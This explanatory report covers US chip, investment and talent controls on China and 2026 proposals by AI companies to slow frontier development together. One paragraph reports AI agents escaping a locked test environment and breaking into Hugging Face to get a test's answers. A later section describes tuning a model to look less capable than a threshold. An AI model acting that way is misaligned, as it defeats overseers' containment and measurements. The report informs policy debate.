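Most American venture money had left China before the rule began. US investors supplied more than 20% of Chinese start-ups' funding in 2017 and 2018 but less than 2% by early 2025, according to Dealroom figures in China Innovation Watch. Some may have left in anticipation of the rule, which President Biden had ordered in August 2023. But Tng and George (2026), in *Where Capital Is Flowing in China’s AI Market*, also blame slower Chinese growth and tighter money worldwide. Venture investment in Chinese AI fell from $23.3 billion in 2021 to $7.8 billion in 2023, according to their figures for PitchBook. It was $11.0 billion in 2024 and $10.5 billion in 2025, the rule's first year. In 2026 it had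 reached $9.1 billion by 12 April.

DeepSeek had no American investors to lose, because the hedge fund High-Flyer owned and financed it. DeepSeek had turned down offers from leading Chinese venture firms and technology companies (Liu, Yang and Osawa, *China's DeepSeek is Raising Money for First Time, At $10 Billion-Plus Valuation*). In June 2026 it accepted outside money for the first time, raising about $7.4 billion, of which its founder, Liang Wenfeng, contributed roughly 40%. Most of the other investors, including the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, got no voting rights and can't sell their stakes for five years. Only the state's AI fund kept a vote (The Decoder, *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, 2026).

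In October DeepSeek raised about $15 billion more, again with Tencent and CATL among the biggest investors, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. The two rounds together total more than twice PitchBook's figure for all Chinese AI venture investment in 2025, but that is still much less than OpenAI and Anthropic have raised.

Other Chinese developers rely on large companies and the state. Alibaba and ByteDance fund their AI work from their own revenue. Government-linked investors took part in fewer than 10 AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025. They have joined private Chinese investors in some of the biggest funding rounds, including one of $700 million for Moonshot AI in January 2026, according to *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026).

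China's government has also begun to restrict American money. In April 2026 its planning agency told Moonshot, ByteDance and another developer, StepFun, not to accept any without official clearance. Lazarus traces this to Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore. Beijing later ordered Meta to undo the purchase.

When the Treasury finished its rule restricting investment in China, Paul Rosen, the official in charge, said that American investors had often provided managerial help and introductions to skilled people along with money, according to Capacity Media's *US Treasury Department restricts US investments in Chinese AI, chips*. A Chinese fund can match the money more easily than the connections. DeepSeek did well without American money or connections, but a weaker start-up might not.

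### People

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring Americans to get a licence before helping to develop or make advanced chips at plants in China, even if nothing they supplied came from the US. ASML, a Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies. One way to avoid the requirement was to change nationality. Gerald Yin, who worked in Silicon Valley for about 20 years before founding the Chinese chip-equipment maker AMEC, had been an American citizen, but the company's annual report for 2024 lists him as Chinese.

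This rule covers chipmaking, so it doesn't by itself stop an American from training models for a Chinese company.

The US also restricts the sharing of some technical knowledge inside the country. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese engineer on its staff, US law treats this as an export to China (a "deemed export"), and the company may need a licence first. The rule does not cover permanent residents, published information, or basic research that the researchers intend to publish. It therefore protects chip designs better than AI methods, many of which are already published.

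Visa limits keep some people from learning these things. Since 2020 the US has barred graduate students and researchers with ties to Chinese institutions that it links to China's military. In May 2025 the State Department said it would "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, including those of students in critical fields. Three months later, however, President Trump said 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome.

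Such limits can easily backfire. In 1950 American officials took away the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, because they suspected he was a communist. They kept him in the country for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the missile programme. American AI research now depends heavily on scientists from China. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that in 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the US.

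Besides US limits on who may come and whom Americans may help, Chinese AI workers face limits from their own government on travel abroad. In 2025 Chinese officials advised AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the US. By May 2026 some people at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed permission to leave the country, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Officials choose whom to restrict by how important they seem to the country, as well as their rank and employer. Two founders of Manus could not leave while the authorities investigated the company's sale.

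In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now also needed permission to travel, even for short trips. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reported that new exit rules had taken effect on 15 September. According to the Thai news site RYT9, officials can stop citizens from leaving if those citizens have broken technology export controls or their departure would endanger the country's industrial or technological security.

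These curbs could drive away some of the people they are meant to keep. The Straits Times notes that an engineer who hopes for an international career may now leave before becoming important enough to need permission.

Governments can restrict where researchers work and travel, but they can't take away what those researchers know, and other countries can train new ones. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of DeepSeek's researchers in 2025 and found that more than half had never left China to study or work, so American visa rules could not have affected them. Many of the others had been abroad and brought what they learned back to China.

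AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, may make limits on people less important. If agents write the code and run the experiments, a company's research depends less on how many people it can hire and more on how many agents its chips can run. If each agent needed one H100, a company with 100,000 H100s could run 100,000 agents, while a rival with equally good staff but 7,000 H100s could run only 7,000. Both companies would still need people to choose many of the questions and judge the answers, but the more of the work agents can do, the more a chip shortage would limit research.

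A company can also start using an agent much more easily than it can hire a foreign expert, by renting an American model over the internet or downloading an open-weight one. In September 2026 Gizmodo reported that China's internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' requests to Anthropic's Claude. If agents become good researchers, a government that wants to keep foreigners from using them will have to control who can become a customer.

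### Why chips are easier to control

Computing power is easier to track than knowledge of a new training method, which can be explained in an afternoon and easily copied. It requires factories, ships, buildings and electricity. Officials can count chips as they leave a factory, ask where they are going and sometimes inspect them afterwards, and large data centres are visible from space.

The best chips also come from very few suppliers, most of them in the US or allied countries.

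| Step | Main suppliers | Chinese alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia, AMD, Google (US) | Huawei |
| Making them | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands) | None in use |
| Other chipmaking machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Naura, AMEC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | CXMT |

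A government that controls one of these steps can hold up the rest. ASML doesn't send its most advanced machines to China, so SMIC has to print fine circuits with older ones, and many of the chips come out faulty. In *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, Heffernan cites an estimate that 26% of SMIC's most advanced chips work, compared with 90% at TSMC.

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data, limits Huawei even more. Epoch AI, a research group, expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028, when it also expects Nvidia to get nine times as much computing power from each unit of memory. Together, these forecasts imply that Nvidia would produce about 100 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of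 memory, it would produce only about 11% as much as Nvidia.

Chip controls have weaknesses too. Chips are small enough to smuggle, their owners can rent them to people in other countries, and better training methods let people do more with fewer chips.

### Bans, permissions and loopholes

In October 2022 the US stopped exports to China of the best AI chips and the machines for making them. Nvidia responded by designing slightly weaker chips for Chinese customers, and DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 of those. In October 2023 the Commerce Department changed the limits to cover the weaker chips and extended its licensing worldwide to stop companies getting around them, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported. Companies headquartered in China need a licence for controlled chips even if the chips are delivered elsewhere, a requirement that the department reaffirmed in May 2026, according to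 Greenberg Traurig. In December 2024 the department also restricted high-bandwidth memory.

President Trump then loosened the controls. In December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell some Chinese customers the H200, a chip from its Hopper generation with more memory than the H100. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the Commerce Department's policy on licences for such chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The government takes 25% of the value of each sale. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained off limits.

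China was reluctant to buy Nvidia's chips. Tom's Hardware reports that one set of rules required Chinese buyers to use their H200s inside China, while Beijing told its companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad. Nvidia still sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter that ended in October 2026. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

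Smugglers buy chips for one country and send them on to China. dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* recounts an American case in which prosecutors say people used hair dryers to move serial-number labels from real servers to dummies, so that inspectors would think the originals had never left. American officials have also accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on banned Blackwell chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns typical of Blackwell in leading Chinese open-weight models. If the method is reliable, a published model contains evidence of which chips its developer used.

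Chinese companies can avoid smuggling by renting chips in countries such as Malaysia. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents them computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, and investigators also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to the Associated Press article *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

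On 16 November the US moved against both practices. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, and data centres that use American chips must check their customers more carefully. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", which suggests that rented chips mattered a lot.

The November rule also revealed a dispute inside the US government. The Commerce Department noted, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that Commerce was holding up tighter controls, and Trump said the Commerce secretary had not wanted to damage relations with China. A country that runs a control alone can change it whenever it wants a better trade deal.

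### Horinger and DeepSeek's Huawei chips

One of China's largest AI data centres is at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it could perform as many operations a second as 81,000 H100 chips. Its chips and buildings cost about $6.4 billion. Epoch's analysts work out a site's electricity use from satellite pictures of its cooling equipment and then estimate how many chips it could hold.

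China's Horinger data centre has only about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch figures reported in Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. China has plenty of electricity, so that isn't the main obstacle. But a Chinese site would have only about 40% of the computing power of an American site using the same amount of electricity, because Nvidia's latest chips are more efficient. Epoch expects Horinger to reach the computing power of 141,000 Nvidia H100 chips in early 2028, by which time Colossus 2 will also have grown.

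China could spread its chips over many smaller sites, so the capacity of a single site doesn't show the country's total. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* puts that total at 2.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. But training one very large model requires many chips working closely together, and Chinese companies compete with one another for the available chips.

DeepSeek has gone further than most in using Huawei's chips. Its V4 model, released in April 2026, runs on them. The two companies have since worked together on programming tools for Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Khaleej Times' *DeepSeek to raise at least $12 billion in Tencent-backed funding* (2026).

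Training a model is harder than running a finished one because thousands of chips have to exchange results continually for weeks, and a fault in one can hold up the others. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns) on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is true and how close China is to training frontier models without foreign chips. If DeepSeek did train on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, Huawei has replaced Nvidia for only part of DeepSeek's work.

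### Whether the controls slowed Chinese AI

Supporters of the controls point to China's shortage of chips. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia. It also warns that if the US allowed China to buy three million H200s, China would gain more computing power in a year than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. By ChinaTalk's estimate, those chips would more than double China's current computing power, since an H200 is about as fast as an H100. Actual sales were far smaller, at $2.4 billion, which would buy about 80,000 chips at a roughly guessed price of $30,000 each.

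Critics say the controls created the competitor they were supposed to prevent. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that this concern helped persuade Washington to approve H200 exports, in the hope that Chinese companies would keep buying American chips and put less effort into their own. Analysts at Bernstein expect Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market to fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8%. Chinese makers already have 41%, according to figures from the research firm IDC in The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports a Huawei executive's claim that Chinese firms had largely overcome the American limits.

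Market share is poor evidence that the substitutes are good, because Huawei would gain share without improving its chips if nobody could buy Nvidia's. Beijing has also told new data centres that receive state money to use only domestic chips. It had been paying for a chip industry since at least 2014, long before the controls, so some of the growth would have happened anyway. But private companies such as DeepSeek had little need to adapt their software to Huawei's chips until the controls gave them a strong reason to.

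Huang argued that China already has enough computing power for frontier AI and can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Huawei does connect large numbers of chips, and cheap electricity helps. ChinaTalk replied that most of the chips in Huang's figures for Chinese production go into cars and washing machines and are useless for training AI. China makes only about a million AI chips a year, many with parts that TSMC made before the controls tightened.

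The limits have held back Chinese models less than they have held back China's computing power. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the US has about 16 times as much training compute as China. That alone would put American models about 13 months ahead. The institute estimates the actual lead at about six and a half months, because Chinese developers recover roughly half the gap through distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of American ones. Chip controls don't stop distillation, but they do limit how many customers a Chinese developer can serve with the resulting models.

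The controls also did not cause the whole gap in compute. Heffernan also cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five American companies would spend $764 billion on AI infrastructure and similar assets in 2026, about 7.5 times the $102 billion projected for four Chinese companies. If a dollar bought the same amount of computing in both countries, spending alone would account for a large part of the difference. But the Chinese companies might have spent more if they could have bought the chips they wanted.

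The controls therefore probably both slowed Chinese AI and sped up the domestic substitutes, with the slowing larger so far. It is hard to tell how much larger, because the stem cell researchers could use RNA interference as a comparison, but there is no comparable case showing how Chinese AI would have developed with free access to Nvidia's chips. The balance may also change, because the shortage is most harmful now, while a chip industry takes years to build and would remain after the US lifted its controls.

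### Advantage, not a shared halt

The stated aim of these limits was to keep American money and technology from helping China's military, intelligence and cyber capabilities. They weren't based on a belief that frontier AI was too dangerous for anyone to build. American companies remained free to train the largest models they could, and the leading ones did. The policy has had some success as an attempt to win a race with China, but it has not stopped any known line of AI research anywhere.

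A longer American lead could make restraint easier. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader takes fewer precautions when a rival is close behind. With a longer lead, the leading companies might use the extra months to test their models properly, though the export controls don't require them to. The model also predicts more danger when competitors care more about beating each other, and China's foreign ministry calls the latest rules "economic coercion". The two governments have nonetheless begun talking about AI.

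A joint limit could use some of the tools the US has built for this contest, such as licences, checks on data-centre customers and ways of estimating computing power from satellite pictures. They work best while China depends on foreign chips. If SMIC and CXMT catch up, the US alone will no longer be able to limit Chinese compute, and any limit that includes China will need Beijing's agreement.

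## AI companies: the 2026 proposals to slow down together

In 2026, several American companies proposed to limit their own work if their rivals accepted the same limits. The chip controls had not restricted what these companies could train.

### The pause letter of 2023

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The institute is a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology. It wanted outsiders to be able to check the pause, and governments to impose one if the companies didn't agree quickly. Tens of thousands of people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Elon Musk signed too, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not, according to *What open letters have been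 written about AI safety?*

No company paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, says this was because none of them trusted the others to follow. Musk registered a new AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter. Two months after the letter, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that AI posed a risk of extinction, but it asked for no restrictions.

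In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) maintains that a pause would have made little sense in 2023. Researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time, he says, because models then were too weak to deceive anyone seriously or to act on their own. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

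### Anthropic's call and OpenAI's different view

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Its reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems in May, though people still chose most of the research questions. The company did not think full recursive self-improvement had arrived, but thought it could come before most institutions were ready.

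Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check on the others. They would also have to agree on what would start and end the pause, and who would decide. None of these arrangements existed, so Anthropic had so far promised only research and meetings.

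The company's example of successful verification was the treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The company conceded that such arrangements took decades to build and that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Satellite pictures of a data centre can't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers.

OpenAI had published a different view the day before. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* reported OpenAI's argument that democratic governments must set the rules, and that no single laboratory, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI. The two positions are compatible, because a government that wanted to slow AI down would also need a way to check that companies had complied. But OpenAI did not say it would pause if others did.

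### The workers' letter

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Sam Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

A week later, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing down, but didn't yet ask any company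 to slow down.

Thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Most of the people asking for a pause in 2023 were outsiders, but this time many of them could have stopped some of the work themselves, at least for a while. They wrote that competition made it hard for any company or country to act alone.

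### September: an essay, an accord and a pause

In mid-September Amodei proposed three steps in his essay. First, each frontier company would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law hindered this. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, above all China.

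Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back what they had developed, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back a finished model protects the public from misuse, but it wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test inside OpenAI.

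On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Amodei and Musk. Each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Each also agreed to bring in an independent auditor and to have a committee of independent directors oversee the results.

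The accord doesn't limit how capable models may be or how fast companies may build them. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026), Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would police themselves. The accord is not legally enforceable. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that it contains no penalties and leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply. Musk described the arrangement as companies grading each other's homework, which he thought better than each grading only its own.

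OpenAI did more that month than the accord required. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, which it later said came "at a real competitive cost". On 28 September it also held back a model called Astra 6.1, which had failed to meet its safety standards in internal tests. OpenAI did not say how long the pause lasted or put a figure on its cost, so outsiders can't tell how much it gave up.

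### What Amodei wants in law

In October Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would let federal authorities block the release of models that could cause mass casualties or severe economic harm. It would also have overridden certain state laws, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to US Congress*. On 30 November Amodei published an outline with a wider reach. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five elements:

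- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess a frontier model's dangers before training it or using it internally, as well as before selling it.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the authorities could block unsafe ones.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Independent experts would work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
- **A waiting period.** A significantly more capable model could not help to build its successors for 60 to 90 days.
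- **Pacing.** The authorities could block training or deployment if a model's abilities passed set limits and the safeguards had not kept up.

He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they followed the rules.

The waiting period is meant to work like a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which slows the chain reaction. Suppose an AI model takes 120 days to build its successor, and each later model needs half as long as the one before. Five new models would arrive within about 233 days. With a 60-day wait after each of the first four, they would take about 473 days, and with a 90-day wait about 593. Each wait adds proportionally more delay than the last, because its length stays the same while the building time shrinks.

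In practice the effect would be smaller, because people and older models could continue the research during the wait. Somebody would also have to decide which models are capable enough for the wait to apply. Anthropic has begun a voluntary wait of only 14 days, which exempts safety work and would stretch the same five generations to about 289 days.

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The company wanted time to protect the model against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions. According to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, which will last at least six weeks,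 and longer if progress by January is unsatisfactory. Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*.

### OpenAI's limits and how to measure them

Altman and Brockman made their own proposal on the same day, based on two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how far AI exceeds human intelligence, though these limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that a company should have to show that its safeguards are good enough before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, than give up human control.

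A threshold requires a measure, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each next word, or piece of a word, before seeing it. If it gives the N pieces that actually follow probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

For example, a model that gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, which means it is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a perfect predictor would score 1. To cap ability, companies might agree not to go below a certain perplexity on a certain text until they had met the conditions.

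OpenAI considers perplexity the closest approximation it has to a model's IQ and wants to use it alongside other tests. It thinks the conditions for passing the first threshold should concern monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing, because more capable models have become harder to monitor. It published its own perplexity record even though such figures are useful to competitors. A common limit would need a passage that no model had trained on and a way to compare models that divide text into pieces differently.

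Companies could find ways around a limit on perplexity. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, can make a model much better at writing programs or running experiments without improving its prediction of ordinary text. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep making its models more capable and still comply. It could also train a model to predict the test passage slightly worse than it otherwise would, so that the model appears to be within the limit. OpenAI's other tests might catch some of this, but the limit would then depend on those tests as much as on perplexity.

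### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's leaders have supported pacing in general terms. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, backed Amodei's September essay, and Pichai signed the accord for Google. Also in September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. This record is consistent with wanting a joint limit but not wanting to slow down first. If the main drawback of slowing down is financial, Google needs a joint limit less than its rivals do, because it can fund frontier research from its other businesses.

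### Why no company wants to stop alone

Anthropic argues that a pause by one company would do little except change who is in front, and could make everyone less safe by letting the least careful developers catch up. OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether others follow comparable standards. Both have nevertheless paused some work alone, so their objection is presumably to pausing alone for long. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a field where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

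Axios describes this collective action problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose companies A and B compete for customers worth 10 units. If both pause or both continue, they get 5 each. If only one continues, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. Each company that continues also adds to the risk of a disaster, which reduces both companies' expected payoffs by 3 units.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
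| A pauses | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −2, B gets 6 |
| A continues | A gets 6, B gets −2 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

If B pauses, A gets 6 by continuing and 5 by pausing. If B continues, A loses 1 by continuing and 2 by pausing. Either way A is better off continuing, and so is B, so both continue and lose 1 when they could each have had 5 by pausing.

A penalty of 2 for breaking an agreement is enough to reverse this. Continuing while B pauses is then worth 4 to A, less than the 5 it gets by pausing. If inspectors catch only some breaches, the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught must exceed 1 in this example, so a penalty of 4 works if they catch more than one breach in four.

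Verification can help even when nobody can impose a penalty. Suppose the pause is meant to last 12 months, the table's payoffs cover the full year, and B resumes work as soon as it discovers that A has cheated. If B takes d months to find out, A gets 6 × d/12 − (12 − d)/12. This exceeds the 5 that A would get by keeping to the pause only if d is more than about 10.3, so A has no reason to cheat if B would find out within ten months. The calculation assumes that A's gains build up evenly over the year. If a few weeks of secret recursive self-improvement could produce a lasting lead, B would have to find out much sooner.

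The next case adds a company C that stays outside the agreement and keeps working. The customers are worth 15 units in total. Each company that pauses keeps 1 unit, and the companies that continue share the rest. The added risk from C's work also takes 3 units from each of the other two companies. The last column of this table includes both C and the penalty of 2.

| What A and B do | A's payoff, no penalty | With a penalty of 2 | With the penalty and C outside |
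|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 5 | 5 | −2 |
| A continues, B pauses | 6 | 4 | −1 |
| A pauses, B continues | −2 | −2 | −5 |
| Both continue | −1 | −3 | −6 |

If C stays out, A does better by breaking the agreement and accepting the penalty, because it ends up with −1 instead of −2. The penalty would have to exceed 3 to keep both companies in. Without a penalty, keeping them in would require B to discover cheating within about five months instead of ten. C gets 10 units by staying out and would get only 5 if it joined and everybody paused, so it has a strong reason to refuse.

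The numbers are invented, and companies that feared a disaster more would find pausing easier. A company that stays out of the pause is less of a threat at first if it is well behind, since customers won't leave for a much weaker model. American and Chinese developers could therefore pose very different threats. If Google kept going while OpenAI and Anthropic paused, it could take their customers almost immediately.

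### What the evaluators can check

Anthropic would verify a slowdown mainly through embedded evaluators, who work inside AI companies as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. They could see whether a company had really stopped a training run. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, they have so far had less access than the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

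Their independence is in dispute too. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. It also notes that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has received money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR takes no money from AI companies. A rival deciding whether to stop work because of an evaluator's report would want to know who pays the evaluator, though these ties don't show that anyone has hidden anything. Amodei's proposed law allows for government testers, who would remove some of the doubt about independence.

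### When competitors may agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn some agreements "per se", without considering the reasons for them. Courts normally treat agreements between competitors to limit output this way, and a joint pause could look like one.

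The risk of a pause therefore depends on its design. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines four versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which companies pause when a model turns out to have dangerous abilities.

| Design | What makes a company pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Its own decision, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
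| Pausing agreement | A contract with its competitors | High, since a court could condemn it per se |
| Shared auditor | Its contract with an auditor, who tells the others to pause when one company's model fails | Uncertain, though easier to defend |
| Legal requirement | A statute or regulation | None for complying |

The companies could argue in court that a joint pause protects the public, but they might lose. In 1978 an engineers' association told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low prices could lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never dealt with the companies. Still, a company that lost could owe three times the damage it had caused,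 and customers and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government doesn't.

The firm commitments, inspections and penalties that make cheating on an agreement less attractive in the payoff table are also good evidence in court that competitors agreed to restrict output. A shared limit on perplexity could raise the same legal problem, because the companies would be agreeing on how good their products may be.

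Other kinds of cooperation carry much less antitrust risk. Companies can probably test one another's models and share accident reports, as long as they don't exchange prices or release plans. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a federal law on joint research, requires courts to judge such projects under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. But it excludes agreements that restrict what the members sell, so Felstead suggests amending it to allow short, reviewable pauses in response to specific dangers.

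In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies were not immune from antitrust law just because officials knew of their arrangements or tacitly approved them. Trump's praise for the accord would therefore not protect its signatories if they used their regular meetings to agree on slower releases. A separate government request to each company, like the NSA's over cryptography, is probably safer if each company decides for itself how to respond.

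The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, but its answer doesn't prevent private lawsuits. New guidelines from the antitrust agencies wouldn't prevent them either. The agencies withdrew their old guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into the subject in February 2026.

Congress could remove the antitrust risk by requiring a pause under stated conditions, since obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. The companies can legally lobby for such a law together, because the Supreme Court has long protected joint petitions to the government. A law would also bind companies that refuse to join an agreement, at least within the United States. Congress could also exempt voluntary pauses from antitrust law. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of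 the AI Frontier*. An exemption without an obligation would let the companies decide when to slow down and protect them from antitrust lawsuits if they did it for profit.

### Self-interest

Anthropic made its June call days after filing confidentially for a stock-market listing. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he didn't think the call was genuine. A policy centre at Fudan University in Shanghai also drew attention to the timing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A company in the lead benefits if everyone keeps their current position.

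Some critics think the rules would help the leading companies, because a new company can't afford the lawyers and auditors that Anthropic can. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, also asks who would keep the regulator in check, since officials with the power to stop AI could abuse that power.

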